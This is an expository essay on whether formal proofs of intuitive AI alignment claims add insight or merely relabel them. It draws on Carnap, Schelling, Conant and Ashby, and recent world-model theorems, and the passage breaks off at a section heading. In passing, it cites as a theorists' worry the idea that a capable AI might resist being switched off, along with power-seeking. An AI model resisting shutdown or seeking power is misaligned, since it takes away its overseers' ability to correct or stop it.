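# When proving an intuitive claim about AI alignment adds insight and when it only renames the claim

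## How an informal claim becomes a theorem

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Much of the work is experimental, but some is mathematical. Theorists often start from claims that most of their colleagues already believe, such as that capable agents will tend to seek power, or that a system which maximizes a rough measure of success will eventually do badly on what the measure stood for. To formalize such a claim, they replace terms like "agent", "power" or "success" with mathematical definitions, so that someone can prove the claim as a theorem or refute it.

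Some formalizations have taught something even to people who already accepted the claim, because trying to prove it revealed a condition that nobody had mentioned. In other cases the theorist built the conclusion into the definitions, so the proof only restated it. Economists and philosophers encountered this difference long before alignment was a field, and the example later in this section comes from economics.

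### Five steps, and what goes wrong at each

A theorist chooses a claim, defines its terms, states the assumptions, proves that the conclusion follows, and translates the result back into ordinary words. Philosophers of science describe applied mathematics similarly. *A Framework for an Inferential Conception of Physical Laws* (Soto and Bueno, 2019) uses three steps from Bueno and French: "immersion" of a physical situation in a mathematical structure, "inference" within that structure, and "interpretation" of the consequences in terms of the original situation. Choosing, defining and assuming all fall under immersion, but they are worth separating because different things go wrong in each.

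An intuitive claim usually has several readings, and the one someone proves is not always the one people cared about. Computer-checked mathematics has made such mismatches easy to count. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examines the Lean code that accompanied many of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026. Of 290 theorems with such code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, while its code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed it did.

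Errors in definitions are harder to notice. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The Xena blog gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Any mathematician who knows Lean would catch that error, but few could check the definitions behind the machine-checked classification of finite simple groups. Those definitions run to about 5,600 lines, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the part on the sporadic groups. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of mathematics that AI has translated into Lean, carries a notice that humans still have to verify whether each formal statement is faithful to the informal one. Everyone agrees on what the informal statements mean in these cases, but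 there is no agreed meaning of "power" to check a definition against. This is one reason why the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's account of explication, the replacement of vague concepts with exact ones, matters for alignment.

A definition can also make a claim trivially true. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling considered the saying that the advantage in a negotiation goes to the side with more "bargaining power". He conceded that this is true if it means only that "negotiations are won by those who win". But if "power" has an independent meaning, such as money, skill in debate or military strength, the saying is often wrong.

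The usual fault with assumptions is that nobody stated a condition the informal argument needed. But a theorist can also assume so much that the theorem applies to no real situation. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict one another, and any conclusion follows from them.

People tend to ask first about errors in the proof, but these matter least here. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Once Lean has checked the proof, which is the fourth step, a reader can focus on the other steps.

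The last step, translating the result back into words, goes wrong when somebody carries over more than the mathematics supports. If a ball is thrown upward at 10 metres per second from a platform 15 metres high, and gravity is taken as 10 metres per second squared, the equation for its landing time has two solutions, 3 seconds and −1 second, and everyone discards the second. Soto and Bueno make the general point that some of the consequences of a mathematical description have no physical meaning, and that sorting them is a separate task from deriving them. The sorting is often easy in physics but harder in philosophy. Hansson observes in *Formalization* (2009) that a representation in formal language always comes from a simplification. The translator has to remember what the simplification left out. In an earlier paper, *La formalización en la filosofía* (2007), Hansson complained that philosophical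 logicians tend to write in an "enigmatic style" and should discuss openly how their models relate to the concepts that prompted them.

### The scandal of deduction

Even if all five steps go well, it is puzzling what anyone could gain from the proof. The conclusion of a valid proof follows from the premises, so in some sense the premises already contained it. In 1973 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called the lack of a good account of how deduction can be informative a "scandal of deduction", alongside the older scandal that nobody had justified induction.

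D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, trace the puzzle to a standard measure of information. On this measure, a statement P carries −log₂ Pr(P) bits, so less probable statements carry more information. If the probability of rain tomorrow is one quarter, "it will rain tomorrow" carries 2 bits, while "it will rain tomorrow or it won't" has probability 1 and carries none. A conclusion Q follows from premises P₁ to Pₙ exactly when "if P₁ and … and Pₙ, then Q" is a logical truth. Logical truths have probability 1, so this conditional carries zero bits, whether the inference is trivial or as difficult as any in mathematics.

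The usual explanation for how a proof can be informative is that people do not see everything that follows from what they accept. Carl Hempel wrote in 1945 that a theorem contains nothing objectively new compared with the postulates, though it may be "psychologically new". Standard logics of knowledge, however, treat a knower as aware of every consequence of what they know. This assumption, called logical omniscience, is convenient, but *Omniscience and Semantic Information* calls it a bit unrealistic. Michael Dummett objected that if theorems were literally contained in their postulates, mathematics would be "merely a matter of getting things down on paper".

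Hempel's answer is correct but incomplete, because "psychologically" suggests that the gap exists only for slow readers. If the premises merely stated the conclusion in compressed form, a mechanical procedure should be able to extract it. Simple logic has such a procedure, the truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. But a table for 30 basic statements has over a billion rows, and one for 300 has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most computer scientists doubt that any shortcut works in all cases. For logic with "all" and "some", no procedure can settle every case, even in principle. Hintikka tried to separate "surface" information, which deduction increases, from "depth" information, which it does not, but his scheme classed every inference in simple logic as uninformative, even those that need a truth table of a billion rows. D'Agostino and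 Floridi instead propose grading inferences by how much a reasoner must temporarily suppose beyond what the premises contain. For example, to derive C from "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C", one supposes A and then, separately, B, though neither is a premise. Deeper proofs need such suppositions nested inside one another.

Computation raises the same question, since a program's output follows from the program and its input. *Two Puzzles About Computation* (2014) answers that much of the usefulness of computing comes from discarding the information we don't need and keeping the information we do.

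All this explains long proofs with surprising conclusions better than it explains alignment theorems, many of which have short proofs and conclusions that the intended readers already believed. The puzzle assumes that the premises are given, but someone who formalizes an intuition starts with the conclusion and has to find premises that imply it. What they learn in the search is not a consequence of the premises, because they did not have the premises yet.

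### More options never hurt

Many people would accept, for example, that having more options can never make you worse off, since you can always ignore the new ones. Let A be a set of options and u(a) the payoff from option a. Someone who always picks the best option gets V(A), the largest u(a) in the set. If adding options turns A into a larger set B, the best option in A is still in B, so V(B) is at least as large as V(A). This proof uses only the meaning of "largest", so it gives anyone who doubted the original claim no new reason to believe it.

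An incumbent firm has a market to itself, and a rival is deciding whether to enter. If the rival enters, the incumbent can start a price war or share the market. This is a single round of the game in Selten (1978), *The chain store paradox*.

| What happens | Incumbent earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Rival enters, incumbent fights | 0 | 0 |
| Rival enters, incumbent accommodates | 2 | 2 |

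Suppose the incumbent can only respond to entry by fighting. The rival would get 0 from entering and 1 from staying out, so it stays out, and the incumbent earns 5. Now suppose the incumbent can also accommodate. If the rival enters, the incumbent would get 2 from accommodating and 0 from fighting, so it will accommodate. The rival can predict this, so it enters, and the incumbent earns 2, which is 3 less than it earned without the extra option.

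The earlier proof fails in this example because it assumes that adding options doesn't change the payoffs of the old ones. Fighting is still on the list after the addition, as the proof requires, but its payoff changes because it depends on the rival's response, which in turn depends on the list. The payoff is therefore u(a, r(A)) rather than u(a), where r(A) is the rival's response to the set of options A. The proof treated r as fixed. The claim that "you can always ignore the new ones" thus relies on an unstated assumption that nobody else reacts to your having them.

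Schelling had recognized this in 1956, with hardly any mathematics. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000, and the seller knows both figures. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now leave the buyer worse off than no deal, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling wrote that in bargaining, the power to constrain an opponent may depend on "the power to bind oneself". He also noted that the seller might pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. A good example may therefore reveal a hidden assumption before a theorem does. Formal notation helps by locating the fault precisely, which gives a way to repair the claim.

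### What the exercise can yield

The repaired claim is that more options never hurt so long as adding them leaves everyone else's behaviour unchanged. If the rival never learns that the incumbent could accommodate, it stays out and the incumbent keeps its payoff of 5. The added clause is a boundary condition, which separates the cases where a claim holds from those where it can fail. Stating it separately from the hidden assumption is useful because we then know what to check in a new case.

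A formalization may also reveal a conflict between claims that all seemed true. Selten's full game repeats the entry decision in one town after another, with a new rival each time. In the last town there are no later rivals to deter, so the chain store accommodates. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the second-to-last town would deter nobody, and the chain accommodates there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, back to the first. Yet it seems clear that a sensible manager would fight early on to build a reputation. Although the game-theoretic reasoning is flawless, Selten did not expect well-informed players to follow it, and he concluded that a theory of human strategy has to allow for limited rationality. He also cautioned, in the abstract of *The Chain Store Paradox*, that he used the story about shops for convenience and did not intend it as a model of a real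 situation.

Sometimes the result is a quantity. *How often does taking away options help*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a simulation of small two-player games with random payoffs. The program found each game's Nash equilibria (outcomes from which neither player gains by changing course alone), deleted one of the first player's options, and compared average payoffs. Losing an option helped the player who lost it usually less than a third of the time, and helped the other player about half the time. As one commenter objected, these figures depend on the choice of games, and nobody has shown that real-life payoffs are random. Still, the figures suggest that the incumbent's trouble is not a rare exception.

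Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018) argue that economic analysis can be useful simply as criticism, even when it doesn't produce a number. In their example, someone predicts the revenue from a new tax using the quantity people buy now. An economist who can't calculate the true revenue can still point out that people will buy less once the tax raises the price.

The exercise may also yield nothing, as it did for the lone chooser, where the theorem was true but added no support for the saying.

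### Theory about machines that do not exist yet

Alignment researchers can experiment only on the systems they have, but some of the claims that worry them most are about systems more capable than any built so far. For a few of these claims, such as that a system would resist being switched off once it was able to, it would be unwise to wait until the experiment is possible. Researchers have to assess those claims by argument, and a proof is an argument that states its premises explicitly.

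In the field's early years, theory had a more specific motive. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which made up most of the field in 2014, described it in a comment on adamShimi (2021), *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*. When the institute's researchers tried to sketch how to align a very capable system, they immediately ran into puzzles about self-reference and counterfactuals. Bensinger took this confusion about basic matters as a sign that they were in no position to find good designs. By 2021, experimental work had far outgrown this tradition, and the institute had also branched out because it feared that time was short. adamShimi defended conceptual work but warned that "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization". adamShimi also wrote that clearing up a confusion by formal means is really hard, partly because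 the formal models seem so much more serious than the fuzzy intuition underneath.

The theorems share a few terms. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program or a person. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, and the agent's performance is measured by how much reward it collects over time. When designers cannot write down what they want, they reward a proxy, a measurable quantity optimized in place of the goal. For example, a school that wants pupils to learn might reward teachers for test scores. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as power, because things like money and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal.

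The most common setting for such theorems is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available to the agent in each, the probability of every next state given the present state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that earlier history doesn't change these probabilities. If a theorist adds an action and leaves everything else alone, the best total reward the agent can reach never falls, for the same reason as with the lone chooser. Other people can appear in the process, but only as part of the fixed probabilities. Unless the theorist changes those probabilities when adding the action, the assumption that nobody reacts is already built into the framework before anyone defines power or states a premise about it.

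## Relabeling: conclusions already contained in the definitions

Suppose people believe that every A is a B. A theorist replaces A and B with exact conditions, A* and B*, and proves that whatever satisfies A* also satisfies B*. The result is a relabeling if it follows from the theorist's definitions and we learn nothing further from it about what the terms ordinarily mean. Usually B* repeats part of A* and leaves out whatever made people care whether something was a B. Schelling's saying about bargaining power is an example if "power" means only whatever wins negotiations.

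Without the definition's second condition, every theorem would count as relabeling, because all theorems follow from their definitions and assumptions. Proof length is a poor guide to whether a result is relabeling, since some very short proofs reach conclusions that few people expected.

### A short proof with a surprising conclusion

Two people start with the same probabilities (the same "prior") and then learn different things. Each now has a new probability for some event, and both new probabilities are common knowledge, which means that each person knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. In the four-page paper *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann proved that the two new probabilities must then be equal, even if neither person knows what the other learned.

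An example shows why "common knowledge" matters. Someone rolls a fair four-sided die. Ann learns only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Bob learns only whether it is a 4. The die shows 1, and each works out the probability that it shows 1 or 4. Ann gets 1/2, and Bob, who has ruled out 4, gets 1/3. Ann can work out Bob's figure because she knows the number isn't 4, and Bob can work out Ann's because she would get 1/2 whether the number was low or high. So each knows the other's figure, and they still disagree. But Bob can't rule out a 3, and if the number were 3, Ann wouldn't know whether Bob had seen a 4. Bob therefore doesn't know that Ann knows his figure, so the figures aren't common knowledge.

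If they talk, they end up agreeing. Once Bob announces 1/3, both know that the number isn't 4. Ann would now say 0 if the number were 3, so when she says 1/2, Bob rules out 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

The general proof divides the possible states into cells separately for each person, who learns which of their own cells contains the true state. If Ann's probability p and Bob's probability q for the event are common knowledge, some set of states M consists of whole cells of Ann's and also of whole cells of Bob's, and Ann's probability is p and Bob's is q throughout M. The event has probability p within each of Ann's cells in M, and these cells cover M without overlapping, so it has probability p within M. The same reasoning with Bob's cells gives q. Since Ann and Bob share a prior, the event has only one probability within M, so p = q.

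The definition of common knowledge doesn't mention agreement, and most people assume that reasonable people can knowingly disagree. If two well-informed economists knowingly disagree for years, at least one assumption of Aumann's agreement theorem must fail for them, perhaps the shared prior.

### Renaming and trivial instances

In the 1970s, AI programmers often gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) objected that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question. He recommended calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that it implements part of understanding. He also accepted names that describe the mechanism, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER.

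Readers can test a theorem the same way, by replacing each suggestive name with a meaningless symbol and asking what further argument connects the symbols to the original words. A valid theorem remains valid after this replacement, so its validity alone shows little. The test is useful because it separates what the theorist proved from what the names suggested.

Another test is to look for trivial instances, objects that satisfy a formal definition although nobody would apply the ordinary word to them. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* lists the possible responses to such an example, which are to write a better definition, give up the concept, or accept that it covers far more than people thought. Economists who say that people maximize utility face the same choice, since any behavior maximizes some utility function. A trivial instance is a bigger problem in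 a theorem's conclusion than in its premise. If a rock satisfies the definition in the conclusion, proving that something satisfies it tells us little, whereas a rock that satisfies the definition in the premise only shows that the theorem applies more widely than its author intended.

Turner (2024), in *Dreams of AI alignment*, applied McDermott's complaint to the vocabulary of AI safety. The post's list of suspect terms includes "agent", "optimal", "power-seeking" and "reward". In reinforcement learning, the reward is a numerical score for a system's behavior that the training process uses to adjust the system. Calling it a reward suggests that the system will want it, which doesn't follow. Turner estimated losing about 3,000 hours to such "word games", and thought that much of the case for AI accident risk depended on them.

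One commenter replied that critics should police arguments rather than language. The commenter used "expectation" to mean a weighted average, was not confused by it, and didn't want to add a disclaimer every time. When somebody else complained that Ajeya Cotra's argument about AI risk depended on the word "reward", another participant substituted "thing that resulted in reinforcement" and found that the argument still held. Turner answered that he concluded people were confused only after talking to them and finding mistakes in their reasoning that mirrored the words.

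The commenters' standard is better for judging a theorem, and substituting another term for "reward" applies McDermott's test. A loaded term is a reason to run the test, which the argument may well pass. It may also fail, as did an early theorem about power-seeking that turned out to contain a tautology.

### Every good regulator

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Engineers at the time often modeled a system before trying to control it, but considered this optional. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Conant and Ashby claimed to prove that it was necessary. From this they concluded that the brain, to the extent that it keeps its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its environment.

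Conant and Ashby's setup has three variables: the state of the system S, the regulator's response R, and the outcome Z = ψ(R, S). The states have fixed probabilities. A regulator is a set of conditional probabilities p(R | S), the chance of each response in each state. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z). Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

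Consider a heating switch in a room with these temperatures:

| | Heating on | Heating off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 20° | 10° |
| Warm day | 30° | 20° |

Cold and warm days are equally common. Suppose the regulator leaves the heating off on warm days and tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to turn it on. The room is then at 20° three-quarters of the time and at 10° otherwise, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. The main step of the proof shows that a regulator can't be optimal if it randomizes between responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state. We can shift some probability towards whichever of those outcomes is more common overall, which makes the distribution more lopsided and so lowers its entropy. Here, always heating on cold days reduces the entropy to zero.

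In an optimal regulator, then, all the responses that occur in a given state lead to the same outcome. We can keep one response for each state and drop the rest without affecting Z, which leaves a function h from S to R. Conant and Ashby call the result the simplest optimal regulator. They write that it is a model of the system in the sense that its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping h".

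This sounds reasonable for the heating switch, because the rule turns the heating on when it is cold and off when it is warm, so anyone who sees the switch can tell the weather. But if the room is so well insulated that all four entries in the table are 20°, "always off" is also an optimal regulator and still a function of S, even though nobody could tell the weather from the switch. Thobani gives the example of a golf green whose slopes carry the ball into the hole from any direction. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is a simplest optimal regulator there, but nobody would say that it models the position of the hole.

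The renaming test gives the same result. Without its names, the theorem is about two variables that jointly determine a third. It says that if the first can respond to the second in a way that minimizes the third's entropy, it can do so without randomizing. This is true and mildly interesting, but no neuroscientist would take it as evidence about brains. The theorem uses "simplest" to mean free of needless randomness and "model" to mean a function of S. A regulator with no randomness is already a function of S, so the claim that the simplest optimal regulator must be a model is a relabeling. The entropy step does have some content, because it shows that removing the randomness does not increase the third variable's entropy.

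Before choosing a definition of "model", Conant and Ashby considered examples such as a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral and subway maps, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They conceded that one might seem able to assert anything, including the claim in their title, and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". But they believed their own case was distinctive enough to escape this objection.

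Later readers found other faults. The mathematician John Baez got stuck on the paper in 2016 because it never clearly stated its hypotheses and conclusion, so he worked out his own guess at the theorem. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected in 2021 that the proof gives the regulator direct access to S, so it has nothing to reconstruct and could just copy its input. The word "every" in the title is also too strong. As Thobani points out, the proof shows only that if good regulators exist, some of them are functions of S, and a function may be harder to build than a slightly noisy device. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a thermostat that held a room at oven temperature would score perfectly. Thobani passes on a reviewer's charitable suggestion that Conant and Ashby thought the hard part was confining the outcome to a narrow range, and that where to put the range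 was a matter of choice.

Thobani lists psychologists and roboticists who nevertheless treat the theorem as proof that a brain or robot needs an internal model. In one of these papers, "model" means a representation that lets its owner simulate possible futures, which is far more than a function of S.

A stricter definition doesn't necessarily help. Control theorists have proved more rigorous relatives of the theorem, known as the internal model principle. In the version Thobani examines, the controller's states must correspond one to one with those of its surroundings, which excludes the fixed putter. Thobani then describes a rock that the day's first wave throws up the beach if the wave is high, or drags down to the seabed if it is low. The waves then alternate between high and low, and the rock's radioactivity serves as a clock. Anyone who knows the rock's location and the clock reading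 can work out the height of the current wave. If we group the rock's states by wave height, they match the waves one to one, so the rock counts as a model of the sea. Thobani concludes that such mappings are too easy to find, and that in a real model some agent has to use the variables to make predictions that help it succeed.

### Repairs with an unknown task

Wentworth's first repair gives the regulator an observation X instead of S. If the regulator maximizes expected utility and contains no needless variation, its response depends on X only through P(S | X), the probabilities of the system's states given what it observed. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the corresponding result for entropy. The post stresses that all these theorems are about behavior, the relation between inputs and outputs, and imply nothing about the regulator's internal structure. It also acknowledges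 that a good regulator might still respond to every input in the same way, so the fixed putter still qualifies under the more general theorem.

In Wentworth's second version, the regulator sees X and has to store some information about it, M, before learning Y, which determines the task. Suppose X is today's weather data and the task is to accept or refuse a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, at a price set by Y. If the price is always 50 cents, the regulator needs to store only whether rain is more likely than not. If the price could be anything from 0 to $1, any two different probabilities of rain call for different decisions at some price between them. At 50 cents, for example, the regulator should refuse the ticket if the chance of rain is 30% and accept it if the chance is 60%. M must therefore distinguish every probability of rain. If the regulator also stores as little as possible,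 M is equivalent to P(S | X).

This version does add content, because it includes a boundary condition that we can check in a new case: for any two different beliefs about the system, some possible task must call for different responses. A fixed response fails whenever the data can support different beliefs. The conclusion is also closer to the ordinary idea of a model as something we keep because we don't yet know what we'll need it for.

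A skeptical post, *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, argues that such results only show that one notion of "containing a model" is equivalent to another. A reply, evidently by Wentworth, agrees "totally" about the original theorem and "at least somewhat" about his own version. The reply may concede too much. People already knew that probabilities are enough for making good decisions, but the condition on tasks explains why a thermostat can do without most of the information that a weather forecaster needs.

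### Models in the eye of an observer

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) make the opposite choice in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, where the theorem covers everything that regulates. They start from pairs (x, y), where x is the agent's state and y is the environment's, and mark some pairs as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good pairs that the combined system never leaves once it is inside.

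An observer can now interpret the agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with x in this set. Suppose the agent acts, receives a sensor reading and moves to state x′. The combined system stays inside the set, so the environment's new state must be one of those paired with x′. The attributed beliefs have therefore changed as a careful reasoner's would, except that the agent may forget some of what it could have inferred. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent regulates successfully if and only if an observer can interpret it this way, with beliefs that always imply that its goal is met.

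The proof matches the conditions one by one, and the paper describes the beliefs and goals as the two original sets "in disguise". The paper's own trivial example is a doorstop, which keeps doors open and has only one state, so the theorem attributes to it a single belief that never changes. A detective who rules out suspects one by one has beliefs that depend on the evidence found so far. The theorem covers both and doesn't measure how much they differ, though Virgo and colleagues suggest looking at how "intertwined" an agent is with its environment. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must start by building a model. Their theorem translates precisely between regulating and having beliefs, but it gives no reason to expect a successful regulator to contain anything more model-like than a doorstop does.

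### Recovering a world model from behavior

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind took the idea of many tasks further in 2024. They considered an agent that must keep making good decisions after parts of its environment start to work differently. If the agent decides optimally under a large enough family of such changes, its decisions determine the part of the environment's causal structure that affects its payoff. If it is only nearly optimal, they determine that structure approximately. The proof assumes that no single policy is best under all the changes, which rules out anything like the fixed putter. It also assumes that the agent's decision affects its payoff directly, without altering the rest of the environment.

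The successor, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), drops that last restriction. It uses a Markov decision process without a reward function. The process has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and constant transition probabilities. The agent sees the current state, never randomizes, and receives a goal such as "reach this state, then that one", possibly with alternatives joined by "or". The depth of a goal is the largest number of steps in any of its alternatives. An agent is competent to depth n, with failure rate δ, if its chance of achieving each goal of depth n or less is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. A world model is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

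The proof obtains this estimate from a choice the agent makes. Suppose we want to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. If its first action is a, it succeeds if the door opens on at most k of the next 100 pulls, and if its first action is b, it succeeds if the door opens on more than k of them. The agent can't influence the individual pulls, so it does best by picking the more likely outcome. If the true probability is 0.3, a perfect agent picks "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 onwards. We can therefore estimate the probability by dividing the value of k where the agent switches by 100.

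For imperfect agents, the theorem bounds the error of the estimate by

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The lever goal has depth 201, counting the opening action and two steps for each pull. With P = 0.3 and a failure rate of 10%, the estimate is off by at most 0.05. We can still extract an accurate model from an agent that fails far more often, if it can handle deep enough goals. Richens and colleagues also tested their extraction methods on agents that strongly violated the competence assumption and still recovered accurate models.

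A second theorem shows that this result does not extend to an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action. Such an agent's choices show which action is more likely to work, but give no useful information about how likely it is to work.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. Agents that randomize still reveal the probabilities if δ is below one half, though the estimates are worse. The result also extends to environments the agent only partly observes. A further theorem requires competence only at goals with two alternatives, which are far fewer than all goals of a given depth.

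A critic could object that "at most 30 of the next 100 pulls" is a forecasting question presented as a goal, so assuming competence already assumes knowledge of the probabilities. The objection is partly right, because the proof relies on such goals, and an agent could be good at everything people normally ask of it without being good at these. But competence is defined only by success, and the result for immediate goals shows that success alone doesn't yield a model. The theorem therefore adds more than the other repairs do. It identifies the kind of competence that requires the information, and gives a procedure for extracting it with an error bound.

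The word "contain" in the title is less well supported. Richens and colleagues show that an outsider can compute the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, and that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a model. They don't show that the agent has a separate component it consults before acting. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Anyone who uses the term to mean a simulator that the agent can run before acting would still have to look for one inside the agent.

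## Whether a definition fits the concept

A theorist can avoid relabeling and still prove something about the wrong concept. Conant and Ashby's definition of "model" was exact enough, but it counted a putter fixed at one angle as a model. Carnap gave the best-known criteria for a definition in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He judged an explication, the exact replacement for a vague concept, by its similarity to the old concept, its exactness, its fruitfulness and its simplicity.

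### Carnap's four criteria

One of Carnap's examples is replacing "warmer", as people judge it by touch, with temperature. The two are similar, because whatever feels warmer usually has the higher temperature. Temperature is more exact, because people can settle disputes with a thermometer. It is fruitful because it appears in general laws, such as the one relating a gas's temperature to its pressure and volume, and those laws are simple.

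Carnap considered simplicity only once a definition had met the other criteria. He required similarity only in most cases, and allowed large differences if they made the new concept more fruitful. Zoologists departed from ordinary usage when they stopped counting whales as fish, but the narrower concept let them state more general laws.

An exact definition is easy to write, but exactness alone doesn't make it useful. Lipton (2010), in *Definitions Definitions Do We Need Them*, calls a prime number p "special" if p + 2 and p + 4 are also prime. One of these three numbers is always a multiple of 3, so the only special prime is 3, and there is nothing more to learn about special primes. The definition of a group, a set with a product, inverses and an identity element, has been far more useful. Paulson (2025) notes in *The concept of definition* that permutations and rotations in space seem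 to have little in common, but both form groups, so a theorem about groups applies to both.

Carnap also wanted theorists to explain which use of a word they had in mind before defining it. Skipping this step can lead to paradox. If a coin lands heads, that supports the claim "the coin landed heads and it will snow tomorrow", because it establishes the first half. The claim implies that it will snow tomorrow, so the coin landing heads seems to support that too. Similar reasoning lets almost any fact confirm any hypothesis. Hempel found a paradox of this kind in 1945.

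Carnap's solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains, was to separate two meanings of "confirm". Evidence E may make a hypothesis H probable, so that P(H | E) is above some threshold, or it may make H more probable than before, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H). Evidence that confirms a claim is guaranteed to confirm its consequences only in the first sense, because whatever follows from a probable claim is at least as probable. If the chance of snow is 10%, a coin landing heads raises the probability of "heads and snow" from 5% to 10%, which confirms that claim in the second sense but leaves the chance of snow at 10%.

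### Changing the subject

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject instead of solving philosophical problems. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart.

In *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, Pinder (2018) argues that Strawson had a better argument than this comparison suggests. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Neither seems mistaken, yet a plate can't be both warm and cold, so it seems to be neither. If we talk only about temperature, the puzzle disappears, because the plate has one temperature whatever anyone feels. But we still don't know which step of the original argument was wrong, or why it seemed right.

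Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for others. He argued that nobody would accuse a bacteriologist who cuts specimens with a microtome of avoiding the problem of how to use a pocketknife. In *Explication Defended*, Maher (2007) finds this reply inadequate because the bacteriologist never had a question about pocketknives, whereas Strawson's philosopher does have a question about ordinary language.

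Maher offers a better defense, in which a formal result helps answer the original question without replacing it. Trying to state the question formally may show that it was incomplete. If the new concept has matched the old one in other cases, we have some reason to expect it to match in this one. We can also translate the proof back into ordinary words and see whether it still seems sound.

Maher applies this to the claim that seeing something that is both F and G confirms the law "all F are G". Any attempt to define confirmation shows that whether the claim is true depends on what else we know. In an example from the statistician I. J. Good, we know we are in one of two worlds. One has 100 crows, all black, and the other has 1,000 black crows and one white one. Each also has a million other birds. If we pick a bird at random and it is a black crow, we are probably in the second world, where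 "all crows are black" is false. Maher then proves, for one formal definition of confirmation, that the claim can fail even with no background evidence, and checks that the proof makes sense in ordinary terms.

Alignment theorists are often closer to the bacteriologist than to Strawson's philosopher. People who fear that AI systems will seek power are worried about the effects on everyone else, not puzzled by the word "power", so a concept that tracked those effects better would be an improvement. Strawson's objection applies when a theorist proves something about a new concept but states the result using the old word, which readers will take in its old sense. The theorist then has to translate the proof back into terms of the old concept, as Maher did.

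### Staying close to a concept and learning something new

Similarity and fruitfulness can conflict. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that a formalization has to match the informal concept, or it will be about something else, but also has to differ from it to reveal anything new. This resembles the older "paradox of analysis", which holds that no analysis can be both correct and informative. Carnap avoided the older paradox by requiring similarity instead of identity, but Dutilh Novaes and Reck think this only makes the problem less severe, since he still required some similarity.

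The word "paradox" may be too strong, because a definition can agree with ordinary usage in every case anyone has considered and still have consequences that nobody had noticed, as the scandal of deduction showed. Carnap's two definitions of confirmation, for example, stay close to what scientists already said but resolve a paradox that those scientists could not.

Dutilh Novaes and Reck cite simple prediction formulas as evidence that departing from intuition can be useful. The economist Orley Ashenfelter predicted the price of mature Bordeaux from summer temperature, rain at harvest and the previous winter's rainfall. His formula ignores how the wine tastes, but it beat predictions based on the price of the young wine, which depends largely on expert tasters. Another formula, for telling psychotic from neurotic patients, was right 70% of the time, while experts were right between 55% and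 67% of the time.

These formulas aren't strictly explications, as Dutilh Novaes and Reck acknowledge. Their advantage over most definitions is that buyers can test them without asking whether they resemble an expert's judgment, because buyers eventually learn what the mature wine sells for. Someone who defines "power" for machines that don't exist yet has no comparable results to check, and has to rely more on similarity.

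### Ad hoc definitions

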